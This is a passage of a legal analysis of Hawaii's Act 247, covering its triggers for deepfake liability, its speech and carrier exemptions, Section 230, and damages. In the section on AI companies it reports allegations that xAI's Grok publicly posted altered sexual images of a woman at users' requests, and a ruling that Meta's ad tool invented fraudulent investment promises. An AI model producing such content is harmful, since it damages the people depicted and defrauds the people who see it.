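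That test is hard to apply to sponsored content. Suppose a travel vlogger posts a twelve-minute video about hiking on Kauai, and for forty seconds the cloned voice of a well-known guide recommends a sunscreen. The vlogger would argue that the video is not an advertisement because it is mainly about hiking. The guide would argue that the forty seconds are a separate message whose only purpose is to sell sunscreen. The guide has the better argument, because otherwise an advertiser could avoid meeting the test by placing its commercials inside longer programs.

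The imitation need only be "used in connection with" an advertisement, so it can appear outside the advertisement itself. For example, a knife seller might post a fake clip of a famous chef telling a funny story, with no mention of knives, and run advertisements beside it. The phrase would help the chef in a lawsuit. CCIA and TechNet complained that it was unclear and might be read broadly, but it stayed in every draft.

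Other commercial uses fall outside this trigger. H.D. 3 also covered an imitation used in connection with a "commercial transaction", which would have included the sale of an audiobook in a cloned voice. S.D. 1 cut those words, following the CCIA markup. A voice actor whose voice a publisher clones for an audiobook must now rely on the harm trigger, unless the publisher also uses the clone to promote the book.

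Charity appeals are another gap in the new law. An animal shelter might use a newscaster's cloned voice to ask for donations, but a donation is hard to classify as a product, a service or a commercial transaction. The newscaster would do better to sue under the older publicity statute, which expressly covers fund-raising.

### Harm

The second trigger applies if the imitation "causes harm". Under the act, harm "includes" injury to reputation, financial loss, emotional distress and the misappropriation of a person's identity for commercial gain. The bill as introduced required only that harm be likely, but the attorney general's department warned that publishers could not predict what that covered. A plaintiff must now show that the imitation actually caused harm. If the school had already decided to dismiss the principal before the fake recording appeared, she could not attribute her lost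 salary to the recording, but she could still cite her distress as harm.

Emotional distress makes this trigger very broad. Act 247 does not require the outrageous conduct or extreme suffering needed for a common-law claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The widower shown weeping and speaking to his dead wife needs to prove only that the video distressed him. Read literally, the act would also cover a woman whose friend publicly posts a cheerful birthday video with her cloned voice singing, if it embarrasses her enough to count as distress. A court might limit the trigger to distress that a reasonable person would feel, but the act does not include that limit.

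The publisher also does not have to intend harm, because "knowingly" applies to publishing the imitation, and "causes harm" describes only a result. The stranger who made the widower's video may have thought it was touching. That would help him resist punitive damages, which require malice, but it is no defense to the claim itself.

The act does not make clear whether the four listed harms are the only ones that count. S.D. 1 wrote them into the trigger as a closed list at the request of CCIA and TechNet, who feared that "legally cognizable harm" might be expansive. S.D. 2 went back to the single word "harm" and a definition that uses "includes." In ordinary legal usage, "includes" introduces examples, and the drafters used "means" for every other term they defined, which suggests that the list is open. However, the act uses "including but not limited to" in its list of carriers, which suggests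 that the drafters knew how to make a list plainly open. The Hawaii Senate's report on S.D. 2 also does not list the change among its substantive amendments, so a defendant could argue that the committees saw no difference between the two versions.

The open reading is more natural, but few cases should depend on it. Suppose a fake video shows a man beating a dog, and an angry viewer breaks his jaw. Physical injury is not on the list, but his medical bills are a financial loss, and the attack would distress almost anyone.

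The act also doesn't specify who must suffer the harm. A fake video in which a bank president announces that her bank is failing might cost shareholders millions and do her little lasting damage. Read literally, the act's harm requirement would be met by the shareholders' losses. But the act's stated purpose is to give remedies to "individuals injured by" imitations, so a court may expect the person who sues to have suffered the harm.

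The requirement of actual harm covers some of the cases that the old false-endorsement trigger covered. The attorney general's department advised deleting the trigger because many of those cases would overlap. They do overlap when a false endorsement damages someone's reputation. But if a deepfake of a professor recommends a colleague's theory in an online lecture, and she loses neither money nor standing, she would have to show that the deepfake distressed her.

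### Fraud, defamation and "other criminal acts"

The third trigger applies if the imitation "is used to commit fraud, defamation, harassment, or other criminal acts". The word "other" implies that the three named wrongs are crimes. Fraud and harassment can be crimes in Hawaii, but defamation almost certainly is not. Under the state's penal code, conduct is an offense only if a statute makes it one, and the official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes confirms that Hawaii has no common-law offenses. The penal code contains no offense of defamation. The ACLU's *Map of States With Criminal Laws Against Defamation* counts 24 states with such laws.

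The odd phrase "other criminal acts" is the result of an edit. The House drafts ended the list with "other unlawful acts", which made sense because defamation is a civil wrong. CCIA and TechNet changed "unlawful" to "criminal" in their markup, and S.D. 1 adopted the change without adjusting the rest of the list. A defendant could now argue that only criminal defamation counts. That reading would give the word "defamation" no effect in Hawaii, and courts avoid such readings. A judge would more likely treat defamation as a separate wrong and "other" as a drafting error.

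A plaintiff will seldom need to have that argument, because a defamatory deepfake nearly always injures someone's reputation, which meets the harm trigger. The change to "criminal" matters more for wrongs not on the list. For example, an imitation used in a breach of contract no longer meets the third trigger and has to qualify under one of the others.

The act does not require a criminal charge or conviction. In a civil case, the plaintiff would ordinarily have to show only that the defendant more likely than not committed the crime. The plaintiff must also prove publication, which excludes much harassment. If a man sends his former wife a fake video of herself every night and shows it to nobody else, he may well be committing criminal harassment, but he has not released anything to the public.

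The phrase "is used" also does not specify who must commit the wrong. Suppose a hobbyist posts a convincing clone of a credit union manager to show off his software, and a stranger downloads it and uses it to defraud the credit union's members. Read literally, the law would make the hobbyist liable for a fraud he did not know about, but a court would probably require a closer connection between the publisher and the fraud. If members blamed the manager and her reputation suffered, she might not need this trigger.

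### Who can sue

While the individual imitated by a deepfake is alive, the right to sue belongs to that individual. If a video combines one man's face with another man's voice and both are recognizable, each man has his own claim. The act's findings refer to protecting Hawaii residents, but the section that creates the claim does not limit it to them. A singer living in California could therefore use the act to sue a Honolulu nightclub that advertises with her cloned voice.

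People deceived by an imitation have no claim under Act 247. Suppose a faked public video shows a newscaster recommending a bogus investment, and a retired couple lose their savings. The newscaster can sue the publisher even if she lost nothing, because the video is an advertisement. The couple can't sue under the act, because its section on civil actions gives the claim only to the person imitated, or to that person's estate after death, despite the act's purpose of helping "individuals injured by" imitations. They would have to sue the scammers for fraud under other law.

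The same limit applies to businesses. If a deepfake of a hotel manager drives away guests, the manager can sue over her own injury, but the hotel cannot use the act to recover for its lost bookings. Nor can a record label sue under the act when someone clones the voice of a singer under exclusive contract. The NO FAKES bill would let a company acquire, by license, the right to authorize replicas of a person's voice. Act 247 does not mention such transfers, so the label would need the singer to sue.

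## Speech, media and platforms the law exempts

Act 247 exempts certain content and certain distributors, so a person imitated in a convincing fake may have no claim even if the fake meets one of the law's triggers. The content exemptions protect everyone who publishes the fake, including whoever made it. The exemption for distributors is narrower and protects a television station that airs a car dealer's fake commercial, but not the dealer.

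The content exemptions cover expression such as parody, commentary and political speech, as well as news illustrations and documentary or biographical portrayals. They also cover advertisements for exempt works, but only if the imitation is relevant to the work advertised.

### How the conditions disappeared

The House drafts attached conditions to these exemptions, and the Senate removed them.

| Draft | Parody, satire, commentary and political expression | News illustration | Art and education | Other speech |
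|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.D. 2 | Exempt if "not intended to deceive a reasonable person" | Exempt if clearly disclosed as altered or simulated | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| H.D. 3 | Same as H.D. 2 | Same as H.D. 2 | Exempt if clearly labeled, with no harm intended or reasonably foreseeable | Not exempt |
| S.D. 1 | Exempt | Exempt | Same as H.D. 3, but only if non-commercial | Exempt if the First Amendment or the Hawaii constitution protects it |
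| S.D. 2 and C.D. 1 | Exempt, along with criticism and scholarship | Exempt | Educational expression exempt; no general exemption for art | Documentary and biographical portrayals exempt, and advertisements for exempt works |

CCIA crossed out the conditions on parody and news in its markup of the bill, and the markup is in the March 23 packet from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General. The Senate Committee on Labor and Technology followed the markup. The committee's report lists the new exemptions under the word "clarifying" and does not mention that a publisher who intends to deceive people could now be exempt.

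The MPA supplied the wording that S.D. 2 added. Much of it matches the federal NO FAKES bill, but the 2025 text of that bill has two limits that the MPA's version and Act 247 lack. It protects commentary, criticism, satire and parody only if they are "bona fide", and its biographical exemption does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the person took part in the work.

Removing the condition about deception mattered a great deal because, under the act's definition of "realistic", the exemptions are needed only for fakes that look or sound real. A crude cartoon of the governor needs no exemption, since no reasonable person would think it authentic. H.D. 2 would have protected a comedian whose imitation of the governor was so good that some viewers believed it by accident, and Act 247 does too, but Act 247 may also protect someone who set out to fool them.

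William Caron, who testified as an individual, warned the senators about this in a letter included in the April packet from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General. He called the exemption "dangerously overbroad" and gave the example of a fake that shows a private citizen committing an invented crime, which its publisher labels "satire". The senators left the deception condition out.

The act may also make plaintiffs prove that no exemption applies. Ordinarily, a defendant who relies on an exemption has to prove it. But the section that creates the right to sue allows an action only if the imitation "is not exempted", which reads like something the plaintiff must prove.

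### A deceptive campaign video

Suppose a candidate's campaign posts an AI-made video ten days before a county council election in which his opponent promises donors she will sell a public beach to a developer. The campaign wants voters to believe the video is real, and many do. Under H.D. 2, the campaign could not have claimed the exemption because it intended to deceive.

Under Act 247, the video is probably exempt as political expression. The opponent could point out that the legislature's findings describe election interference as a malicious use of deepfakes. She could also argue that a fabricated promise is false evidence, not expression. But the legislature removed a condition that covered exactly this case. Showing that the video was defamatory would not help her, and the attorney general could not use the act against the campaign, because none of the chapter applies to exempt content.

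She could still sue for defamation, though the lawsuit would come too late to affect the election. As a public figure, she would have to prove that the campaign knew the video was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That is usually difficult, but a campaign that fabricated the video could hardly deny knowing it was false.

### A biographical film

A studio making a film drama about a living surfing champion could use AI to recreate her face and voice on screen without her permission. The exemption covers a representation of the individual "as the individual", with "some degree of fictionalization", so the studio could invent a conversation between her and her coach. It could also use the imitation in the trailer, because she is the film's subject.

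It is less clear how much the studio could invent. If the film showed her rigging a contest she had won honestly, she would argue that this went beyond "some degree" of fiction. The act gives no measure, so a court might ask whether the film as a whole still told the story of her life.

The biographical exemption covers only portrayals of a person "as the individual." If the studio gave a dead actor's face to an invented detective, it would not be portraying him as himself, so the exemption would not apply. His estate could sue within ten years of his death, most likely for misappropriating his identity for commercial gain.

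### A fake clip posted as "commentary"

The former student who posted a fake recording of a school principal making racist remarks should not qualify for the exemption just by captioning it "my commentary on how this school is run". The exemption covers content that "is" a form of commentary, whatever its publisher calls it. The recording offers no opinion about the principal and only makes listeners believe she said something she did not say.

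He would have a much better case if he had made a ten-minute video criticizing her discipline policy, in which her cloned voice read aloud emails she really wrote. The voice would be fake and might fool people, but it would be used for recognizable criticism. In cases between these two, a judge would have to decide whether to consider the whole video or only the imitation. If the whole video counts, a publisher could protect almost any fake by surrounding it with enough opinion.

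The news exemption raises a similar problem. A television station could illustrate a report on a fraud trial with an AI reenactment of the defendant signing checks, and Act 247 would not require it to tell viewers that the scene was synthetic. A website that invented both the fraud and the video would have a weak claim to the exemption, because the exemption covers "news reporting" and the video would not illustrate a real report.

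Whether the act exempts satirical advertisements is less clear. Suppose a mattress company runs a funny but lifelike commercial in which a deepfake of the governor falls asleep during a speech. The company would argue that the commercial is exempt as satire, since the satire exemption doesn't exclude commercial uses. The governor could reply that the act has a separate exemption for advertisements, which covers only those that promote exempt works, and that this limit would matter much less if any humorous advertisement were exempt anyway. The text supports both readings, but the governor's is probably better.

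### The deleted catch-all and labeling duty

S.D. 1 also exempted "any other use" that the First Amendment or the Hawaii constitution's free-speech clause protects. This catch-all came from the CCIA markup. In its April testimony, the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General recommended deleting it because it might defeat most of the bill's labeling duty. The First Amendment protects advertising to some extent, but the government may still require advertisers to disclose certain facts. Under S.D. 1, an advertiser who left the AI label off an imitation could have argued that its commercial was protected speech, so the whole chapter, including the duty to label, did not apply. Alternatively, the department suggested limiting the catch-all to non-commercial uses.

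The MPA wanted to keep the catch-all. Caron wanted it removed, arguing that courts should interpret constitutional protections and that an undefined exemption "could swallow the entire bill". The senators deleted the catch-all in S.D. 2. Less than three weeks later, the conference committee also deleted the labeling duty, so the department's reason for removing the catch-all no longer applied. The committee did not restore the catch-all, and its report does not explain why it deleted the labeling duty.

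A defendant can still argue that the Constitution protects a particular deepfake. The catch-all would have let a judge who agreed dismiss the case under the statute itself. Without it, the judge would have to read a listed exemption broadly or hold that applying Act 247 to that deepfake is unconstitutional.

Artists are most likely to notice that the senators deleted both the exemption for artistic use and the catch-all. The attorney general's department had called the word "artistic" subjective and ambiguous in March. The MPA's amendments removed the artistic exemption but kept the catch-all, which would have protected many of the same uses. A gallery installation might, for example, use the cloned voice of a retired newscaster to read love poems, without her consent and to her distress. If the work is not parody, does not comment on her and does not tell her life story, the artist's best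 defense is now the First Amendment.

The removal of the labeling duty hurt audiences more than victims, because Act 247 does not require anyone to tell audiences that a voice or face is synthetic. The drafts would have required a label on every non-exempt realistic imitation published without consent, even a harmless one, and suggested the wording "This is an AI-generated depiction". But they let the person imitated sue only over an imitation that met one of the triggers, so a missing label alone would not have given anyone a claim for damages. At most, the attorney general might have sought a court order in a case of widespread distribution.

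### Carriers

The carrier clause exempts "any medium used for the publication or dissemination of third-party content". It lists newspapers, magazines, television networks and stations, streaming services, cable systems and transit advertisements as examples. The exemption does not cover "the underlying conduct", so whoever supplied the fake remains liable. It favors media companies over other speakers, which may raise a separate constitutional problem.

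H.D. 2 and H.D. 3 had a carrier clause only in the part on synthetic performers in advertising. CCIA's markup added one to the deepfake chapter. The version of that clause in S.D. 1 protected a medium that had disseminated an unlawful "advertisement". The MPA asked the senators to change that word to "content", and they did in S.D. 2. The Hawaii Senate's report on that draft does not list the change, so the committees may have counted it among their "technical, nonsubstantive amendments".

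The change can make it harder to sue a broadcaster. Suppose a radio host plays a recording from a listener that appears to catch a hospital director mocking patients, and the host knows it is fake. Because the recording is not an advertisement, S.D. 1 would have let the director sue the station. Under Act 247, she can sue the listener, but the station will argue that it only disseminated third-party content. She would have to show that the host did more, for example by presenting the recording as genuine.

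A carrier loses the exemption for content it makes itself. A station would lose it, for example, if its production department cloned a newscaster's voice for a local dealer's commercial. A streaming service is exempt when it carries an independent producer's film, but it would need one of the content exemptions for its own productions.

Social networks are not among the listed examples, but the list is expressly open-ended, and they mostly distribute other people's content. CCIA's April letter described the clause as a shield for "publishers and platforms", and Caron objected to it on that ground. A plaintiff could argue that the listed media generally select what they carry or sell space for it, while social networks let almost anyone post, but that seems a weak reason to exclude them.

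### Whether a court could order a platform to remove a fake

Section 230 also protects social networks by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Act 247 states that it does not "limit or expand" this protection. Hawaii could not have limited it anyway, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws.

Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, and a plaintiff might argue that it covers the right to control one's own voice and face. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit applied it to a newscaster's claim under Pennsylvania's right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Hawaii, had held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception includes only federal intellectual property. Unless the Ninth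 Circuit's rule changes, the exception will not help people who sue platforms under Act 247 in Hawaii's federal court.

Section 230 also protects users who pass on other people's material. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article online was not liable for defamation. The former student who made the fake recording of the principal would not have this federal defense, but a parent who reposts it could raise it, even if she leaves the recording up after the principal proves to her that it is fake. It is still worth writing to the parent, because many people would take the recording down.

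Under Act 247, a judge could order the former student to delete his post and punish him for contempt if he refused. The judge probably could not order the social network to remove it, because the carrier clause exempts the network from the chapter and Section 230 is another obstacle. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, but a divided California Supreme Court overturned the part that ordered Yelp to remove them. The lead opinion relied on Section 230. A victim can still send the platform a copy of an order against the poster and ask it to remove the post voluntarily.

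California's AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Judge John Mendez ruled against the law in August 2025, in a case brought by X and others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez relied on Section 230 and said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", as the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reported. The decision does not bind judges in Hawaii, but a similar Hawaii law would face the same Section 230 objection.

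A more recent ruling helps plaintiffs a little. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from lawsuits, so a platform cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects the defense (Mike Masnick, in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt). In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argued for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that services will therefore have to fight long and costly lawsuits. Some platforms might settle to avoid that. A platform sued under Act 247, though, could also ask the judge to dismiss the claim under the carrier clause.

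### AI companies

Neither the carrier clause nor the Section 230 clause mentions companies that make AI tools. The ban on creating an imitation, which H.D. 2 dropped, would have covered them most directly. If a customer asks a video generator for a fake of a councilmember and then posts it, the company has shown the video only to that customer, which is probably not a release to the public. The councilmember could argue that the company "caused" the later post, but the act covers only knowing publication, and the company would seldom know about that video.

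A company is in a weaker position when its own tool posts the fake. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes a proposed class action over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could tag Grok under a photograph and ask it to edit the picture, and Grok would post the result as a public reply. One plaintiff says Grok posted at least six altered images of her within two days. Another plaintiff, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her, which did not appear on X.

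That difference could decide whether the company is liable, given how Act 247 defines "publish". xAI's chatbot released the images of the first plaintiff to the public, though the user who asked for them also caused their release. The company did not publicly release any images of the fourth plaintiff. Both women would also have to show that the act covers still images, which is in doubt. The court in San José has not had to consider any of these questions. The dispute there has been over whether to pause the case and move it to Texas.

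xAI would probably blame the user. In July 2026 the company sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, noted that it was facing suits that argued the opposite, that xAI itself was responsible.

Section 230 protects a company only for information that someone else provided. If the company is responsible even "in part" for creating the content, it loses that protection. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California issued two rulings on March 24, 2026, that show how this applies to AI tools.

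In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors lost money on a nearly worthless Chinese stock after clicking on fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. At least 86 versions of the ads featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America market analyst. The investors alleged that Meta's own advertising tool had generated some of the text and images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Judge Seeborg cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about 10 percent weekly returns. The tool added promises that were not in the request, including "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg held that the scammers may have inspired such language but Meta had created it, so Section 230 did not justify dismissing the case.

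In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, the fraud was similar, but the plaintiffs argued only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed the case, finding that the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, and that Meta had only supplied neutral tools for distributing the advertisements.

Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) covers both cases and what followed. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggests that *Bouck* could mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model produces. In June, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case because a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims, so the Section 230 ruling was never tested at trial.

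Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026), lawyers who analyzed *Bouck* for companies that sell or buy advertising, give the main argument against the decision. The argument is that an AI tool should count as neutral under the logic of earlier cases, because it depends on what the user types and works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. That argument is stronger for a tool that rearranges an advertiser's pictures than for one that invents a person's words. They also point out that the decision does not bind other courts.

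A platform's liability under Act 247 depends mainly on who produced the imitation. Suppose a gym in Hilo types a triathlete's name into a platform's advertising tool, and the tool generates a video of her praising the gym. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, the platform helped create the unlawful content and could not rely on Section 230. The carrier clause should not protect it either, since the video would not be purely third-party content. If the gym had uploaded a finished deepfake and paid the platform to promote it, *Suddeth* would protect the platform. The platform should also be protected if its tool had only added a brighter background, because the background does not make the video unlawful.

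The triathlete would still have to prove that the platform published the video knowingly. In *Bouck*, Meta said it had not known what was in the advertisements because software had reviewed them. Seeborg was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to use the software. Eric Goldman's blog criticizes this part of the ruling as superficial, arguing that courts need to think harder about when a company "knows" what only its software has reviewed. Seeborg was discussing a California claim for aiding fraud, so a Hawaii court could treat knowledge under Act 247 differently.

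### The argument over a removal duty

CCIA and TechNet argued in March that the person who posts a harmful fake should be responsible for it, not the service that hosts it or the company whose tool made it. They wrote that a service cannot tell from a video alone whether it is parody or whether the person shown consented, and that an AI company knows even less when a user first asks for the video. They warned that companies might withdraw useful tools to avoid liability. They also worried that courts might read an order to remove a fake as a duty to keep every copy from reappearing, which would require "expensive and invasive monitoring".

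In their letter, they did accept that a service should be liable if it failed to promptly remove a specific imitation after receiving a court order or a detailed notice about it, unless it reasonably believed that the content was exempt. But the markup attached to the letter contained the blanket carrier exemption, with no notice procedure. The legislature adopted the markup, so platforms received more protection than was requested in the letter.

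Caron asked the senators to deny the exemption to platforms that know about unlawful content and fail to act. The practical case for this is strong, because a victim may be unable to identify an anonymous poster, and an order against one person does not remove copies that strangers have made. Imua Alliance, whose letter is in the same packet, told the senators that survivors often face "ongoing, repeated harm once synthetic content is released", and damages paid years later do not stop a video from circulating. But a removal duty could also suppress legitimate satire, since a politician or a business could send notices about it and a cautious platform might delete it without checking.

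Section 230 would probably have blocked Caron's proposal for most of what users post online, as it did California's law, although federal law separately requires platforms to remove intimate images. Hawaii had more freedom with carriers that distribute content offline. If a television station keeps airing a commercial after a newscaster proves that it uses a clone of her voice, Section 230 does not protect the station, but Act 247 does, because its carrier clause has no exception for carriers that know the content is fake. The legislature could have required carriers to stop distributing a fake after receiving proof, at least on television, radio and in print.

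## What a successful plaintiff can recover

A person who wins under Act 247 can obtain an injunction, money damages, punitive damages and attorneys' fees. For money damages, the plaintiff can choose between actual damages and up to $25,000 "per advertisement". The main uncertainty is whether someone imitated in a video that advertises nothing can claim any of the $25,000. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a lawsuit under the act.

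### Orders to remove a fake

Many victims will want the fake taken down more than they want money. Act 247 allows "injunctive relief, including" an order to remove the imitation or stop distributing it. The word "including" leaves room for other orders, such as a ban on posting the same video from a second account.

A judge cannot use the act to stop a deepfake before it is published, because every private remedy requires a publication that has already broken the law. A woman whose former boyfriend threatens to post a fake video of her would have to seek a restraining order under other laws.

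Even after a release, a final judgment can take a year or more. A plaintiff who wants faster relief can ask for a preliminary injunction. She generally must show that she will probably win and that money could not repair the harm done in the meantime. Judges are reluctant to silence a speaker before deciding that the speech is unlawful, so a fake commercial should be easier to stop early than a fake political confession.

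If a gym in Hilo removes a deepfake of a triathlete and posts a different one a week later, a court order limited to the first video would not cover the second. Her lawyer should therefore ask for a ban on any further imitation of her in the gym's advertising. An order to delete the voice model behind the videos would be harder to get, because the act does not prohibit making or keeping such a model.

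### How "per violation" became "per advertisement"

The bill's drafts through H.D. 3 would have let a plaintiff recover both actual damages and up to $50,000 "per violation."

CCIA and TechNet objected to "exorbitant statutory damages", money that a court may award without proof of the exact loss. In their markup, which is in the March 23 packet from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, they cut the figure to $25,000, replaced "violation" with "advertisement", and put "or" between the two remedies. They argued in their letter that the bill would encourage frivolous lawsuits, but did not explain the change to "advertisement".

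The Senate Committee on Labor and Technology adopted all three changes in S.D. 1. Its report mistakenly describes the cap as falling "from $50,000 per advertisement to $25,000 per advertisement", when the earlier cap was per violation. The committee may not have noticed that it was changing more than the amount.

William Caron's letter on S.D. 1, in the April packet from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, also mistakenly described the old cap as "per advertisement". CCIA made the opposite error when it thanked the senators for reducing the maximum "per violation". Its own markup had removed that phrase ten days earlier.

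The clause then stayed the same through S.D. 2 and the conference draft, and neither committee report lists a change to damages.

### Whether the $25,000 is only for advertisements

On the narrow reading, a plaintiff can claim the $25,000 only if the imitation involved an advertisement. The fake recording of the school principal promotes no product or service, so she could not receive statutory damages and would have to prove her actual damages.

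The drafting history offers some support for this reading. Courts usually assume that a legislature means to change the law when it replaces one word with another. The senators also could have broadened the damages clause in S.D. 2, when they replaced "advertisement" with "content" in the carrier clause, but they left "per advertisement" in place.

The narrow reading also fits how the triggers work. Because the advertising trigger does not require harm, a triathlete shown in a flattering fake commercial might have no actual damages to prove. Statutory damages give her something to recover. A person who sues under the harm trigger has already suffered some harm and can ask for compensation.

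The broad reading treats "per advertisement" as a way of counting statutory damages rather than a limit on who can recover them. The act offers a single list of remedies to anyone whose imitation is unlawfully published, without separating plaintiffs by what made the publication unlawful. The Senate report on S.D. 1 likewise describes a choice between statutory and actual damages for "an individual or an individual's estate", with no exception for fakes that are not advertisements. The committee would probably have mentioned it if it had meant to deny statutory damages to most victims of defamation and harassment.

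There is also a plausible explanation for how the word got there by accident. In its markup, CCIA copied the carrier clause from the part of the bill on advertising and broadened most of it to cover any third-party content, but left in the phrase "any advertisement in violation of this chapter". It may have used the word just as loosely in the damages clause.

The Hawaii Office of the Governor took the broad view, describing the cap as $25,000 "per piece of content", but it did so only after the legislature had voted.

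The narrow reading is stronger. The broad reading requires a judge to replace a defined term with another, and the act does not indicate whether the replacement should be "violation", "imitation" or "piece of content". Still, the committee's mistaken report gives a plaintiff a respectable argument, so her lawyer should claim statutory damages in the alternative.

Even for commercials, the act does not specify how to count repeat broadcasts or edited versions. If a car dealer airs one fake endorsement sixty times, counting each broadcast separately would raise the maximum from $25,000 to $1.5 million. The act defines an advertisement as "a message", which suggests that repeats of the same commercial count once. A shorter version for Instagram is less clear because it is arguably a new message.

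### Three examples

How much the readings differ depends heavily on the facts. In the first invented case, a gym runs three different advertisements with a deepfake of a triathlete, and she proves that she lost a $40,000 sponsorship as a result.

In the second, an angry customer posts a fake video in which an electrician boasts about skipping safety checks. The electrician proves $8,000 in canceled jobs, and a jury values his distress at $6,000.

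In the third, a man posts twelve sexual deepfake videos of a former coworker. She has only $2,000 in therapy bills, but a jury values her distress at $50,000.

The table leaves out punitive damages and attorneys' fees. It counts each post as one violation under H.D. 3.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Maximum under H.D. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fake endorsements | $40,000 in actual damages, or up to $75,000 | Same | $190,000 |
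| One defamatory video | $14,000 in actual damages | $14,000 in actual damages, or up to $25,000 | $64,000 |
| Twelve sexual videos | $52,000 in actual damages | $52,000 in actual damages, or up to $300,000 | $652,000 |

The triathlete's choice is riskier than the table suggests, because the act sets a maximum for statutory damages but no minimum. Statutory damages would leave her better off only if the court awarded more than about $13,300 per advertisement. It could instead award, for example, $1,000 for each, a total of $3,000. The act doesn't list factors for setting the amount or specify whether a judge or a jury decides it.

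Caron complained that victims would have to "gamble" in this way. Act 247 has no rule on when a plaintiff must choose. The risk would be smaller if Hawaii courts followed federal copyright law, which lets a plaintiff choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment. The triathlete could then see what the jury awarded for her actual loss before choosing.

The dispute over "advertisement" is worth at most $11,000 to the electrician. If he had lost a $90,000 contract, he would ask for actual damages under either reading of the word.

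The coworker has far more at stake. Her case also shows why statutory damages are useful to people without large bills. To recover for distress, she would probably have to testify about the videos and let the defendant's lawyer question her about her mental health. A jury might sympathize and award much more than $50,000, or might award very little.

She might qualify for statutory damages even on the narrow reading if the man was selling something. If he posted each video as a teaser for a paid subscription site, the videos could count as twelve advertisements. If a single advertisement promoted the whole collection, the maximum would be $25,000.

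Performers could also lose out. Suppose a publisher clones a voice actor's voice for an audiobook that earns $80,000, and the actor would have charged $4,000 to narrate it. Because the audiobook is a product, not an advertisement, her financial claim may be worth only the $4,000 fee on the narrow reading. Act 247 does not expressly give her a share of the publisher's profits.

### Punitive damages

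A plaintiff can also recover punitive damages "where malice is proven". The "or" in the damages clause does not affect these, so she can seek punitive damages on top of whichever other form she chooses.

The act sets no standard of proof for malice. Hawaii courts would almost certainly require clear and convincing evidence, the standard the state supreme court set for punitive damages in *Masaki v. General Motors* (1989). That is more demanding than the ordinary civil standard, which requires a plaintiff to show only that her account is more likely true than not.

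*Masaki* allows punitive damages for several kinds of conduct, including malice, willful misconduct and conscious indifference to the consequences. Act 247 mentions only malice. A defendant who was reckless but had no ill will toward the victim could argue that the legislature deliberately excluded reckless conduct.

"Malice" also has a special meaning in defamation cases, where public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That meaning would not work well here, because a person who knowingly publishes a deepfake usually knows that it is fake. Nearly every defendant who lost would face punitive damages, even the stranger who thought his video of the weeping widower was touching. The man who posted the twelve sexual videos probably should face them, especially if he sent the links to the woman's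 new employer.

The act does not cap punitive damages, but the federal Constitution limits them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional. Nine times the coworker's $52,000 in actual damages would be $468,000. A judge might still find that excessive, and few individual defendants could pay it.

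### Attorneys' fees

Attorneys' fees may decide whether a case is worth bringing. The electrician could easily spend $60,000 on a lawyer to recover $14,000. Act 247 lets him ask for "reasonable attorneys' fees and court costs", so a lawyer might take the case without being paid in advance. A judge would review the lawyer's hours and rates and could reduce the amount. The lawyer would still risk losing, or winning against a defendant who has no money.

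Under the act, only the individual imitated or their estate can recover legal fees, although a winning defendant may be able to recover them under other laws. Hawaii's anti-SLAPP law, adopted in 2022, lets defendants seek early dismissal of weak lawsuits over speech on matters of public concern and recover legal fees if they succeed. A politician who sues over an obvious satire could therefore have to pay the satirist's legal fees.

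### Adding other claims

Act 247 preserves "any other available remedy", so a plaintiff can combine a claim under the act with older types of claims. The electrician could add a defamation claim, which sometimes allows a jury to presume damage to reputation without proof of a specific loss. That would help him if customers had stopped calling but he could not prove why.

The triathlete could add a claim under the older publicity statute, which guarantees at least $10,000 for an infringement and also lets her recover the gym's profits. But either side can recover legal fees under that statute, so she might have to pay the gym's if that claim failed.

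She should not expect to collect twice for the same loss. Suppose she asked for $75,000 in statutory damages under Act 247 and $40,000 in actual damages under the publicity statute. She could point out that Act 247 requires a choice only between its own remedies. The gym would answer that both sums compensate her for the same three advertisements, and a court would probably agree. That objection would not apply to the gym's profits, because they are not part of her loss.

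### Claims after death

An estate may sue "for up to ten years after the death of the individual", whereas a defamation claim in Hawaii ends when the defamed person dies.

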